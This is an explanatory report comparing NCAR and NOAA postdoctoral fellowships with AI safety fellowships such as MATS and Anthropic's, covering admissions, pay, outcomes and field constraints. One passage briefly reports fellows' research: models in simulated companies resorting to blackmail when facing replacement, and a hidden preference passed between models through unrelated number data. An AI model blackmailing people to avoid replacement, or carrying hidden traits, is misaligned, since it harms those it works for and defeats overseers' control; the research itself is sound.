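When jobs are scarce, a fellowship may help a former fellow win a professorship that another applicant would have taken, leaving the field with the same number of professors. In the early 1960s, extra people probably enlarged the field, because departments had trouble finding staff. In 2024, 23 percent of the new doctorates in the statistics center's survey were still looking for work or further study when they answered. A fellowship now probably affects who gets permanent jobs more than how many there are.

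### Fellowships without a center

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for weather forecasting and ocean research, set up its fellowship program differently. UCAR has managed the Climate and Global Change fellowships from the start, but the fellows work all over the country. J. Michael Hall of NOAA founded the program in 1990, when an international research program called Tropical Ocean Global Atmosphere was collecting huge amounts of data and, according to NOAA, there weren't enough trained climate scientists to analyze them. Meteorology had a similar problem in 1958, but this time the science was already well funded.

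UCAR's *Climate & Global Change (C&GC) Postdoctoral Program* sets out the current terms. Each fellow works with a host scientist at an American university, research institute or federal agency, who submits a mentoring plan with the application. The host provides an office and pays any unusual research costs, while UCAR employs and pays the fellow. The program prefers new graduates looking for their first postdoctoral job.

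UCAR counts 275 fellows and has published each one's name, university, subject and host. Its *History and Progress Report* lists the first 218, appointed from 1991 to 2016. Only ten of these spent any of their fellowship at NCAR. About a quarter went to MIT (21), Harvard (19) or the University of Washington (15).

Competition was about as strong as at NCAR. In the first year, 57 people applied for eight fellowships. By 2005 there had been 1,080 applicants for 115 places, according to NOAA (2005), and in 2014 there were 148 for eight. In 2007 UCAR appointed ten fellows on an annual budget of $1.7 million, or about $170,000 for each two-year fellowship. At that rate, the invented program with 500 fellows would have cost $85 million, which is about $1.1 million for each extra researcher if it added 75, and $8.5 million if it added ten. Each fellow also did two years of research, which alone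 may be worth most of the cost.

UCAR lists the jobs of former fellows class by class. *CGC Class 10* covers people appointed around 2000, and *CGC Class 22* covers those appointed in 2012:

| Job listed | UCAR's *CGC Class 10* | UCAR's *CGC Class 22* |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or lecturer | 7 | 5 |
| Other university post | 1 | 2 |
| Government agency or its contractor | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 2 |
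| Total | 9 | 10 |

These lists are more informative than a collection of success stories because they include everyone in each class. One member of the 2012 class went to work for an investment fund and another for a science center in Atlanta. The lists are undated, though, and some of these people have probably changed jobs. The earlier class also had 12 more years to find a professorship.

Fifteen of the 19 were at universities, compared with about half of NCAR's alumni. This doesn't show that NOAA's plan works better. Two classes are a small sample, and people who choose to work with a professor for two years may already have wanted to become professors. NCAR's alumni also include people who went straight into jobs at NCAR, which a fellow in a university department would be less likely to do.

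One case in the records illustrates the selection effect, with the committee choosing a strong scientist who then did well without the fellowship. In 1998 it offered a place to James Randerson, who turned it down, and an alternate took his place. By 2011 a James T. Randerson, almost certainly the same person, was at the University of California, Irvine, and hosting one of the program's new fellows.

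The program's alternates could also be followed up. From 2001 to 2004 the committee chose seven finalists and four alternates each year. Three of the 16 alternates got a fellowship when a finalist didn't take one, and the other 13 missed out. Thirteen people are too few for a statistical test, but a study of the alternates from all 35 years might include enough people to detect a large effect.

Although the fellows were spread around the country, they were still vulnerable to cuts in NOAA's budget, which allowed only four new fellows in 2024, from 118 applications. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld the program's money. Ten fellows went on unpaid leave and that year's applicants never received offers, according to The Daily Climate's *Fellowship for U.S. climate scientists paused amid federal budget review*, which summarizes a report in *The New York Times*. In 2026 private foundations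 paid for six new fellows, whom UCAR chose from 123 applicants.

### Do fellows stay connected?

People involved with NCAR's program often mention the connections it creates. Davis told UCAR in 2014 that departing fellows "form an important part of the web connecting NCAR and universities". Mary Hayden thought a past director's continuing support had probably helped.

This is plausible, but both of them were working at NCAR at the time. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often former fellows write papers with NCAR's scientists or with each other, or how often they hire one another's students. Haacker and colleagues found that alumni are active mentors, but this doesn't show that they mentor within a network the program built.

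NOAA's program has somewhat better evidence. In 2021 NOAA reported that almost 20 of its nearly 250 former fellows had gone on to host new ones. UCAR's class lists show who they were, and at least 15 had done so by 2016. Cecilia Bitz, a fellow in the class of 1999, hosted Malte Stuecker at the University of Washington in 2016. Ten years later Stuecker, now at the University of Hawaii, is one of two hosts for Glenn Liu, who is among the six new fellows in UCAR's *Congratulations to the 35th Climate & Global Change Postdoctoral Fellowship Awardees!*

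Some of these ties probably existed before the fellowship. Nicolas Gruber, a fellow in the class of 1998, hosted Gian-Kasper Plattner at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002. But both had doctorates from the University of Bern and studied the carbon cycle, so Plattner may well have found Gruber through Bern. The number of hosts is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because successful climate scientists take on postdocs with or without a fellowship. It would help to know how many people who narrowly missed a fellowship later became hosts.

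Former fellows also help choose new ones. Gruber and Adam Sobel were the first to join the selection committee, in 2005, and by 2012 four of its six members were alumni. Alumni know what a fellow needs to succeed, but they may prefer applicants who resemble them, which could gradually narrow the range of people admitted. UCAR's report has no information on whether this happened.

The program had to work to create a community because its fellows were scattered. In June 1994 it held its first summer institute, a five-day meeting in Steamboat Springs, Colorado, for 40 fellows and senior scientists. It usually held another every two years, with the stated goal, among others, of developing a sense of community. It also organized an annual lunch for past and present fellows at the American Geophysical Union's December conference. Sixty people came in 2016, at most about 28 percent of the 218 fellows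 appointed by then. That is a respectable turnout for people who had finished up to 23 years earlier, although many would have been at the conference anyway.

About 15 NCAR fellows work in the same town at the same time, so they can get to know each other without a special meeting. This should create closer ties, and coauthorship records offer a fairly simple way to check. Someone who arrived in 2010 on a two-year fellowship overlapped with the class of 2011 but not the class of 2012, and the two classes were otherwise similar. If fellows wrote many more papers with people they overlapped with than with people they missed by a year, the program would be the likely cause. The publications are public, but the study would need a list of fellows with their dates, which only NCAR has.

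### Did NCAR take people the universities needed?

The department heads who feared in 1958 that a national center would draw scientists away from the universities were thinking mostly of permanent staff. Fellowships caused a milder version of the problem, because every new graduate who went to Boulder was unavailable to a university for a year or two, and some never came back.

The program's defenders can point out that, if Haacker and colleagues' figure is representative, about 300 of the roughly 600 people who have held fellowships now work in universities or finished their careers there. Some came from other fields or countries, so universities may have gained people they would not otherwise have had. There were also too few fellows in Boulder at any time to empty university departments, even in 1966, when the ten fellows equaled 29 percent of that year's new American doctorates in the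 field.

The defense would be stronger if NCAR published how many fellows it kept. A fellow who takes a permanent job at the center, as Hayden did, is a gain for NCAR and possibly a loss for a university. There is nothing wrong with this, and people can also move the other way. The former fellow Eric Barron spent much of his career at universities before he returned to lead UCAR. But without the number, it is impossible to say whether the exchange favored the universities.

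A more serious objection is that NSF could have paid for the same fellows to work in university departments, as NOAA did. The departments would have had their help for two years and a chance to hire them afterward. NCAR would answer that no department can match its range of specialists and equipment. That range matters more to a chemist who needs to learn about storms than to a meteorologist who already has a good adviser in mind.

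NOAA's plan also didn't spread the benefit evenly among universities. A quarter of its fellows were at MIT, Harvard and the University of Washington, so a small department would have gained little more from NOAA's program than from NCAR's unless it hired a fellow at the end of the fellowship.

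## How do AI safety fellowships and residencies work, and what have they produced?

Most AI safety fellowships last between ten weeks and six months. Fellows, who often have a background in computer science, mathematics or physics, work full time on one project with an experienced researcher as mentor. The project might be a method for catching an AI agent that sabotages its task, or a study of how governments could inspect AI companies.

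Nonprofits run many of these programs. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory updated in November, includes the ten-week ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England; LASR Labs in London, which pays £15,000 for 13 weeks; and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, California, which pays $8,400 a month for five months. Most programs in the directory don't require a doctorate or published papers.

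Residencies are usually for more experienced people, but the word has no fixed meaning. MATS, a nonprofit research program, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, each run both a fellowship and a residency. The terms below come from MATS and Anthropic, and from cleverhack for the MATS residency:

| Program | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical projects |
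| Anthropic fellowship (2026) | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month |
| MATS residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | no preset limit |
| Anthropic residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year | a budget for each resident |

Fellows use their computing budget to run and train AI models. MATS's budget has grown quickly. Each fellow received $12,000 for the whole summer 2026 program, but a fellow on a technical project in winter 2027 could spend more than that in a month.

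### MATS

MATS has run fellowships since the winter of 2021–22, mostly in Berkeley and now also in London. Its summer 2026 program was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It then added an autumn program and now runs three a year.

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and can message them between meetings. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help them plan and deal with practical obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

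Twelve weeks is a short time to learn a field and finish a project, but many MATS fellows stay longer. They can apply for another six to 12 months at $7,680 a month, with continued mentoring, and MATS accepts more than 80 percent of those who apply. For many fellows, the 12 weeks are more like a trial period for an appointment of nine to 15 months.

Mentors have the most influence over the research question, but they differ in how much they leave to fellows. In summer 2026, a group that builds tests of defensive cybersecurity assigned the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of when people could justifiably trust an AI system, planned to discuss topics with each fellow and settle on one by the second week. Several others proposed projects but accepted suggestions.

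One large group of mentors, from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere, began with a meeting where dozens of researchers pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some before stating their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project usually became its main mentor and made the main decisions.

This saves time, since a newcomer could easily spend half the program looking for a good question alone, but it gives fellows less practice at choosing problems. MATS expects them to become more independent as the program goes on, and those who get the extension have longer to do so.

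### Getting into MATS

MATS received 878 completed applications for its winter 2024–25 program and 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Without duplicates, the summer 2026 total was 2,203. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows what happened to them:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100 |
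| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5 |
| Mentors invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6 |
| Mentors ranked | 189 | 8.6 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7 |

MATS used language models for much of the early sorting. One screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and language models scored the rest using written criteria. MATS forbade applicants to use such models to write their applications. For empirical research, the most popular track, research skill made up half of the total score, technical skill 35 percent, and qualities such as communication 15 percent. MATS also reduced the research score of applicants whose experience was far from the projects they wanted, by 15 percent or, in more distant cases, 40 percent.

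A particle physicist who deserved 80 points out of 100 on every part would get a total of 64 after the reduction for distant experience. MATS says it welcomes people without machine learning experience, and some do get in, but this formula made it harder for them to reach a mentor.

Applying again seems to help. Mentors ranked 15.2 percent of the 567 people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2 percent of the 1,633 who had not, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*. Most of the difference arose before the mentors saw the applications. Some returning applicants had probably improved, and weaker applicants may not have applied again.

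For winter 2027, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test for all applicants and up to two standard assessments for empirical research. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer.

### A longer MATS program

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for the winter 2027 intake of its residency for people who want to pursue their own research. Residents keep ownership of their ideas, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The residency has up to 30 places a year, according to cleverhack.

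MATS offers three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people from neighboring fields, such as machine learning professors, who need time to build a record in AI safety. Anchor is for people with a two-year research plan, and Incubation is for those who want to start an organization. MATS asks Anchor applicants to explain why two years as a staff researcher would suit them better than a doctorate or postdoc. MATS doesn't require published papers or AI safety experience, but applicants must show that they can make progress on an open-ended problem.

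Residents have to justify their progress at the end of each block of research by submitting their results and next objectives to a panel of MATS staff and advisers, according to MATS's *How it works*. Bridge residents also get help finding a job. The residency is too new to have outcomes.

### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot in March 2025. It planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months, mainly mid-career technical professionals, and wanted each to be first or joint first author of a paper. By the autumn of 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and the fellowship had been shortened from six months to four.

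Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, as many MATS mentors do, and fellows choose one and develop it with a mentor. The projects must fit the company's research priorities. Fellows mostly use models and tools that are also available to outsiders. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said it could not sponsor visas, which excluded many foreign applicants. MATS sponsors visas for its Berkeley fellows.

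Competition for places is probably stronger than at MATS. cleverhack repeats an estimate from a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants got in. The figure is third-hand, but it implies about 32 people, a plausible size for one cohort.

Anthropic lists several well-known projects by its fellows. One group put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail. Another group found that a model can pass a trait to a second model through data unrelated to that trait. A model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. An earlier fellow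 developed a method that can block new types of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic used this work in the safeguards for its own models.

These are substantial results for projects of a few months. The fellows' own contribution is harder to judge, because Anthropic's researchers proposed the projects and helped carry them out.

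The fellowship now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems among the tracks for January 2027. Research on either could help a company build more capable models, whether or not it makes them safer. Anyone counting new safety researchers would need to count these fellows separately.

Anthropic has also begun to recruit people from fields much further from AI. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a four-month post for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others, with pay of $100,000 to $167,000. Each fellow gets a defined project and helps test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own subject. This is partly product development, though Anthropic includes AI safety among the subjects where such reasoning matters.

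Anthropic opened applications for the residency in November 2026. The program is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research full time. They don't need a background in machine learning, and the company gives them time to study it. Anthropic wants them for their ability to judge which research is worth doing, but they will work on problems that its own researchers have outlined. Newcomers may well need problems outlined for them at first, especially in a six-week placement.

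### Universities and governments

Universities and governments run fewer of these programs. The University of Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme in AI ethics mostly brings in people who are already prominent, so it is closer to a visiting appointment than to training for newcomers. The university's *Fellows* page lists Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the standard AI textbook, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, among the senior fellows. They work on projects about the ethical problems of AI. The page does not give pay, length of stay or number of places.

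Governments mostly take part through programs run by other organizations. In summer 2026, for example, MATS fellows could work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

People who want to study policy are more likely to go to GovAI, a research organization with fellowships in London and Washington. Its 2026 winter fellows in Britain worked from January to April. In January, GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) described fellows as doing a research project "of their choice". In October, its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) described a project "under expert guidance". GovAI may have changed only its wording, since a supervisor can guide a project the fellow chose.

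### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

The most detailed evidence on what fellows do next comes from a survey MATS conducted in early and mid-2024. MATS contacted alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Their situation differed from that of today's fellows because MATS was smaller and AI companies had fewer safety researchers.

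Of those who answered, 49 percent worked or interned on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or on controlling AI systems, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78 percent that MATS reported as working in the field, but people at research organizations usually have a salary and colleagues, while independent researchers often depend on short grants. One of the alumni found independent research too stressful to continue.

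About 68 percent had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45 percent had written, so the 68 percent may include people without a journal or conference paper.

MATS also asked whether the publications would have existed without the program, and 78 percent replied that they "possibly" or "probably" would not. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines two very different levels of confidence. Only 8 percent said MATS had made their publication much better.

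Eighty-two percent of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. About 63 percent had met a research collaborator through the program. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS.

Some former fellows reported drawbacks. One said the experience had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in it. Another thought they would have learned more engineering by staying in an engineering job, and a third said taking time away had slightly harmed their relationship with their PhD supervisor.

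Three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. By their own descriptions, which MATS reported, one worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic and another was on its pretraining team. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The third was helping startups that aimed to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound much like capabilities work.

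MATS first counted five such people, then corrected the number to three because two had not finished the program in the period it was studying. Two of those three answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics, so its published share of 1.4 percent represents one person out of 72.

The small count of three doesn't settle how much MATS helped the companies build stronger models. Safety researchers at AI companies usually chose the alignment category, and people disagree about whether such work makes the public safer or mainly helps the companies sell their products. A survey in which people classify their own jobs cannot resolve that disagreement.

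### Newer figures

In 2026 MATS reported that 75 percent of its pre-2026 graduates were working in AI alignment, transparency or security. A few months earlier it had reported 80 percent for pre-2025 graduates. The lower figure includes more recent graduates, who had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving the field.

MATS had about 446 alumni in January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. If nearly all of them had graduated before 2026, the 75 percent amounts to roughly 330 people. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage. In 2024 it was looking up where each former fellow worked, usually from public information, so the percentage may cover nearly all alumni and be more reliable than a survey.

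MATS conducted another survey in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful, and it treats the results as an upper limit on the program's effect. Its analysis also contains errors or unexplained categories. In the table, which covers the 106 respondents whose most recent program was the fourth (summer 2023) or later, about 95 percent worked at AI safety organizations and about 81 percent at leading AI companies, so most people must have been counted in both groups. The accompanying summary puts the share at safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more.

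The publication figures from that survey look more plausible. About 77 percent of the people in the table who finished before the summer 2025 program had published since MATS, compared with about 36 percent of the summer 2025 participants, who had only just finished. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* points out that publication captures only some kinds of impact. A fellow who joins a government may do valuable work and never write a paper.

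Anthropic has reported lower figures for its fellows as the program has grown. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it said that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had received a full-time job offer. By the autumn, it was reporting that over 65 percent had published and over 35 percent had joined the company.

The decline is probably smaller than it looks. Some people turn down their offers, and recent fellows may have papers that are not out yet. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a mid-2026 University of Chicago listing in the company's own words, also gives the 80 percent figure for only one of the earlier cohorts. Still, a larger program may find it harder to produce a paper from every project.

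Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a permanent job there, so the four-month fellowship is partly a job interview. More than a third of fellows then join the company, which is a good result for its recruiting but weaker evidence that the field has grown, because Anthropic might have hired some of them without the fellowship.

### Who is missing from the figures

More than half of MATS alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. If the 72 respondents were 46 percent of alumni, MATS had about 157 alumni, including about 85 nonrespondents. Among respondents, 78 percent worked in the field. The share of all alumni would be about 36 percent if none of the nonrespondents did, and about 90 percent if all of them did. The true share is probably nearer the upper end, given MATS's later figures, but the survey alone can't establish that.

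MATS publishes nothing comparable on the applicants it turned down, who now far outnumber its fellows. In summer 2026 about 2,080 applicants received no offer. Some will have joined another program or found a job in AI safety directly. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, wrote in an online comment before the 2024 survey appeared that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. He added that fellows with experience in the field generally thought MATS had been much better than their alternatives. These accounts are useful, but Kidd was defending the program, and the fellows were comparing it with alternatives they hadn't taken.

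Some fellows would have entered the field anyway, so a high share of alumni working in AI safety is partly a selection effect. Mentors in 2026 were more likely to rank applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organization, and most of those applicants must already have had some contact with the field. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which also suggests they were determined to do this work.

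MATS, like NCAR, could estimate its effect by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. In summer 2026, 63 applicants whom mentors had ranked received no offer at first, while 126 did. Those groups are large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who stay in the field. The effect would be harder to measure if some of the 63 got in from the waiting list or on a later attempt.

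Some people also attend more than one program. Several of the 2024 respondents had attended other courses, and a MATS fellow can go on to a fellowship and then a job at Anthropic. Both organizations can count that person as a success, so adding their totals together could count the same person twice.

### What limits the field's growth?

MATS argues that more people should be trained because the field has too few. In its call for winter 2027, it described reducing the risks of powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. If that means too few people want to do the work, it is inconsistent with MATS's own admissions figures, since 2,203 people applied for 126 places.

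A shortage of good enough people is more plausible, but Kidd's earlier comment is evidence against that too. When Kidd wrote it, MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants, compared with less than 6 percent in summer 2026, and Kidd already thought the program was turning away able people. Kidd added that organizations were struggling to grow even with extra money. On this view, the field had enough capable junior people and enough funding, but lacked organizations able to employ them.

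GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) supports a similar conclusion about AI governance. In July GovAI wrote that there was more important work than organizations to do it, and more funding for ambitious projects than ever before. It responded by paying people for a year while they started something new, with $150,000 in initial funding from partners. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* likewise calls the bottleneck "increasingly organizational", and MATS created a track for founders in autumn 2026. MATS therefore takes both positions, which are compatible if the scarcest talent is the ability to run an organization.

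But new organizations would need experienced researchers to supervise their staff, and these are already scarce. In the 2024 survey, the MATS mentors who helped fellows least were generally short of time or new to mentoring. A former fellow who starts an organization a year after the program is likely to be in the same position. If the field lacks experienced mentors, dividing them among more organizations could make supervision worse.

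Anthropic's residency rests on a related argument. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that as AI models become more capable, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in research. If so, the field should recruit senior scientists, who often have that ability already, and not just large numbers of newcomers who can run experiments. But Anthropic still recruits newcomers. In its call for January 2027 fellows, it said that it cared much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials.

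Each of these organizations runs its own training program, so it is not surprising that each sees a shortage of the people it trains. Better evidence would be the number of qualified applicants for each job in the field and how long the jobs stay open. Without that evidence, a lack of applicants seems the least likely limit. Money is probably not the main limit either, at least for established programs, since MATS raised its pay from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 in winter 2027 while running more programs.

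A shortage of experienced supervisors seems to be the tightest constraint, and a shortage of suitable jobs may be another. Jobs could be scarce despite MATS's high placement figures, because those figures may include people living on grants, as the 2024 figure did. That year 39 percent of respondents still wanted help with job recommendations, and one had been applying for AI safety positions for years.

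People outside the programs have a harder time. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg described applying for short-term jobs in AI safety for several months, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". After reading many mentors' project descriptions, Garg collected those from four programs, including MATS, and analyzed the kinds of research the programs offered training in.

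## Which features of NCAR's program could AI safety programs use?

No AI safety program seems to have modeled itself on NCAR's, so any argument for copying a feature is an inference from how that feature worked at NCAR. Adopting some features would mean cutting most of a program's places, and AI safety programs already have versions of others.

### Two years instead of a few months

NCAR lengthened its fellowships from one year to two, which gave fellows time to learn a subject and do some research before they had to look for a job. The main part of MATS's autumn 2026 program lasted ten weeks, but when MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it said that about 75 percent of fellows continue for another six to 12 months. If 90 of that summer's 120 fellows do so, the average stay will be between seven and a half months and a year.

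The case for two years is strongest for people who arrive with little research training. NCAR's fellows have all finished a doctorate, but in MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 20 percent of respondents had a PhD and 40 percent had only a bachelor's degree. A guaranteed term would also make it easier to choose a risky question. A MATS fellow who wants the extension presumably needs to show progress in the first few weeks, which favors projects that produce results quickly.

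However, mistakes in selection do less harm in a short program. MATS can see how a fellow and a mentor work together before it pays for another year, while NCAR offers up to two years based largely on a three-page proposal and a CV. Longer terms also mean fewer fellows. The stipends and mentoring that support 120 people for an average of seven and a half to 12 months would support only 38 to 60 people for two years.

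A program could keep the 12-week trial and lengthen the extension to 21 months, to match NCAR's two years. During an extension, MATS now pays $7,680 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. At those rates, the 21 months would cost about $330,000 per fellow. Fellows in their second year would probably need less supervision and could help newcomers, which would be useful in a field that is short of mentors. MATS already offers a residency of up to two years to a smaller number of people.

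### The fellow's own question

NCAR's fellows can choose their subjects because the program pays their salaries and no senior scientist's grant depends on their work. AI safety fellows more often start from a mentor's idea. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows typically define their projects with their mentors in the early weeks, and some rethink their first plan. MATS's *Summer 2025* says that fellows become more independent as the program goes on.

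More freedom would give fellows practice at choosing problems, which Anthropic considers an increasingly important part of research. It would also widen the range of subjects, because if 100 mentors propose most projects, even an important subject gets few fellows when none of the mentors cares about it.

But NCAR's fellows have already finished one long project. Someone with a bachelor's degree who spends six weeks of a ten-week program looking for a question has only four weeks left to work on it. One former fellow told MATS that the most valuable part was quickly learning how experienced alignment researchers understood the world, and working on a mentor's question is a good way to do that.

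Fellows could first spend 12 weeks on a mentor's project, then use the extension for one of their own. During the extension, the mentor would spend an hour or more a week on work that might not help their own research. NCAR asks the same of its scientists, but they work for the center that admitted the fellow. An AI safety program whose mentors work for other organizations might have to pay them for that time.

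### A program with no research territory

MATS already works much like the Advanced Study Program, which has no research group of its own to staff. Its mentors have come from competing companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI and the think tank RAND. Anthropic's fellowship is quite different because its projects must fit the company's priorities.

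One objective of NCAR's program is to draw attention to subjects that need more emphasis, which is easier for a program that has no research of its own to protect. MATS did something similar in autumn 2026, when it first offered tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

Still, neither program can be completely open. NCAR is unlikely to accept an applicant whose subject nobody there studies, and a MATS applicant needs a mentor who wants them. MATS would also find it harder than NCAR to place a fellow between two groups, because NCAR's laboratories share an employer, whereas a researcher at Anthropic and one at OpenAI would probably have to keep unreleased models and results from each other.

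A program could reserve a few places for strong applicants whom no mentor picked and find each one an adviser in a neighboring subject, though NCAR doesn't do this. These fellows would get weaker supervision, so the arrangement would suit experienced people better than recent graduates.

### Seminars for people from other fields

In the fall of 1966, a physicist at NCAR could take Sydney Chapman's course on the ionosphere and hear talks on ocean currents and crystals in the same week. AI safety programs also hold seminars, but newcomers seem to learn much about AI safety informally. One MATS alumnus described getting a better picture of the field as "an osmosis process" that involved seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties.

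That probably works well for someone who already knows machine learning. An economist or a neuroscientist would learn faster from a planned course, and the course might make mentors more willing to accept them. NCAR's summer colloquium may be the cheapest feature to copy. A program would pay travel and living costs for 25 graduate students to attend a two-week meeting on one subject, and neither the students nor the lecturers would need to make a long commitment.

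Lectures on AI safety would go out of date faster than lectures on convection, and people can already take introductory courses online. Some evidence suggests that meeting in person has more effect. Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports the funder's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked to list the four main influences on their careers, 25 percent included a university group and 2 percent included an online introductory course in AI safety. The comparison is rough, because more of the respondents may have belonged to a group than taken the course, and the funder was partly evaluating its own grants.

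Seminars could also keep researchers in a young field on good terms with those in neighboring fields. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for the same funder, examined deliberate efforts to build new fields, chosen partly for their resemblance to research on AI risk. Fellowships, workshops, courses and research centers often worked. But cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology may have grown more slowly because their advocates disparaged cryobiologists and chemists, and sought popular attention before doing much technical work.

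A program that invites machine learning professors to lecture, as NCAR invited oceanographers and mathematicians, is less likely to antagonize them. Muehlhauser looked at cryonics and nanotechnology only briefly, though, so those cases are weak evidence for what AI safety programs should do.

### Visits that return people to universities

A visiting scientist at NCAR kept a permanent job elsewhere and was expected to return to it. AI safety programs mostly move people into the field's own organizations. MATS reported in its call for summer 2026 that 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and 10 percent had co-founded startups in the field. Those figures don't show how many work at universities.

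Some fellows do return to their universities. In the 2024 survey, one had gone back to a PhD at Imperial with an idea from MATS that they hoped to turn into a thesis project. Another had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety. NCAR's planners wanted visitors to influence their departments in this way. A professor can supervise students for decades after a visit, so in a field short of supervisors, a place for a professor may be worth more than a place for a graduate.

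An AI safety program that wants visiting professors to return to their universities would have to set pay with that in mind. NCAR's allowances are meant to let a visiting professor roughly break even. Anthropic's residency, with pay equivalent to at least $350,000 a year, is for people who want to change careers, so it will probably take more professors from universities than it sends back. A nonprofit could offer an allowance like NCAR's and require visitors to hold a post at their home institution.

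Even then, professors who went home would lose the program's computing budget. Letting them keep it for a year or two would probably do more for their research than a longer visit.

Safety organizations could also lend their own researchers to universities, on the model of NCAR's affiliate professorships of 1965. But if they did this now, they would be lending the people they can least spare.

### One host and one funder

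According to Hallgren, the university committee thought in May 1958 that getting all its government support from one agency was undesirable. By 1964 UCAR's trustees had decided that NSF alone should pay for NCAR's operations. The plan to break up NCAR now threatens the fellowships along with everything else at the center.

AI safety programs belong to many organizations in several cities, but some of the largest share a donor. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* identifies Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work. Its team for recruiting and training people gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Multiplier. The team's biggest grantees include MATS; Constellation, a Berkeley research center that has run the Astra Fellowship; and 80,000 Hours itself, a career-advice organization. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several programs at different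 organizations could shrink in the same year.

A single host still has advantages. Fellows at NCAR can get to know specialists in other subjects because everyone works in one town, and most respondents to MATS's survey counted their peers among the most valuable parts of the program. Roberts also argued, reasonably, that a single sponsor would be steadier, and NSF did support the center for more than six decades.

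But several donors could fund a program at a single site, so that losing any one of them would remove only part of the budget. Private foundations kept NOAA's fellowship program going in 2026 after the government withheld its funding.

### Companies that own the systems

A consortium of universities runs NCAR. Scientists discussing the proposed institute in January 1958 raised the fear that the military would come to dominate meteorology, and said the institute would need close ties to universities. Any university with instruments can observe the atmosphere, but AI companies own the most advanced models, which safety researchers most need to study. This gives the companies a stronger hold on AI safety research than the military had on meteorology.

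METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what this means for outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outside researchers can't check much of the reasoning. A fellow inside a company may see such evidence, but probably can't publish it or take it to another job.

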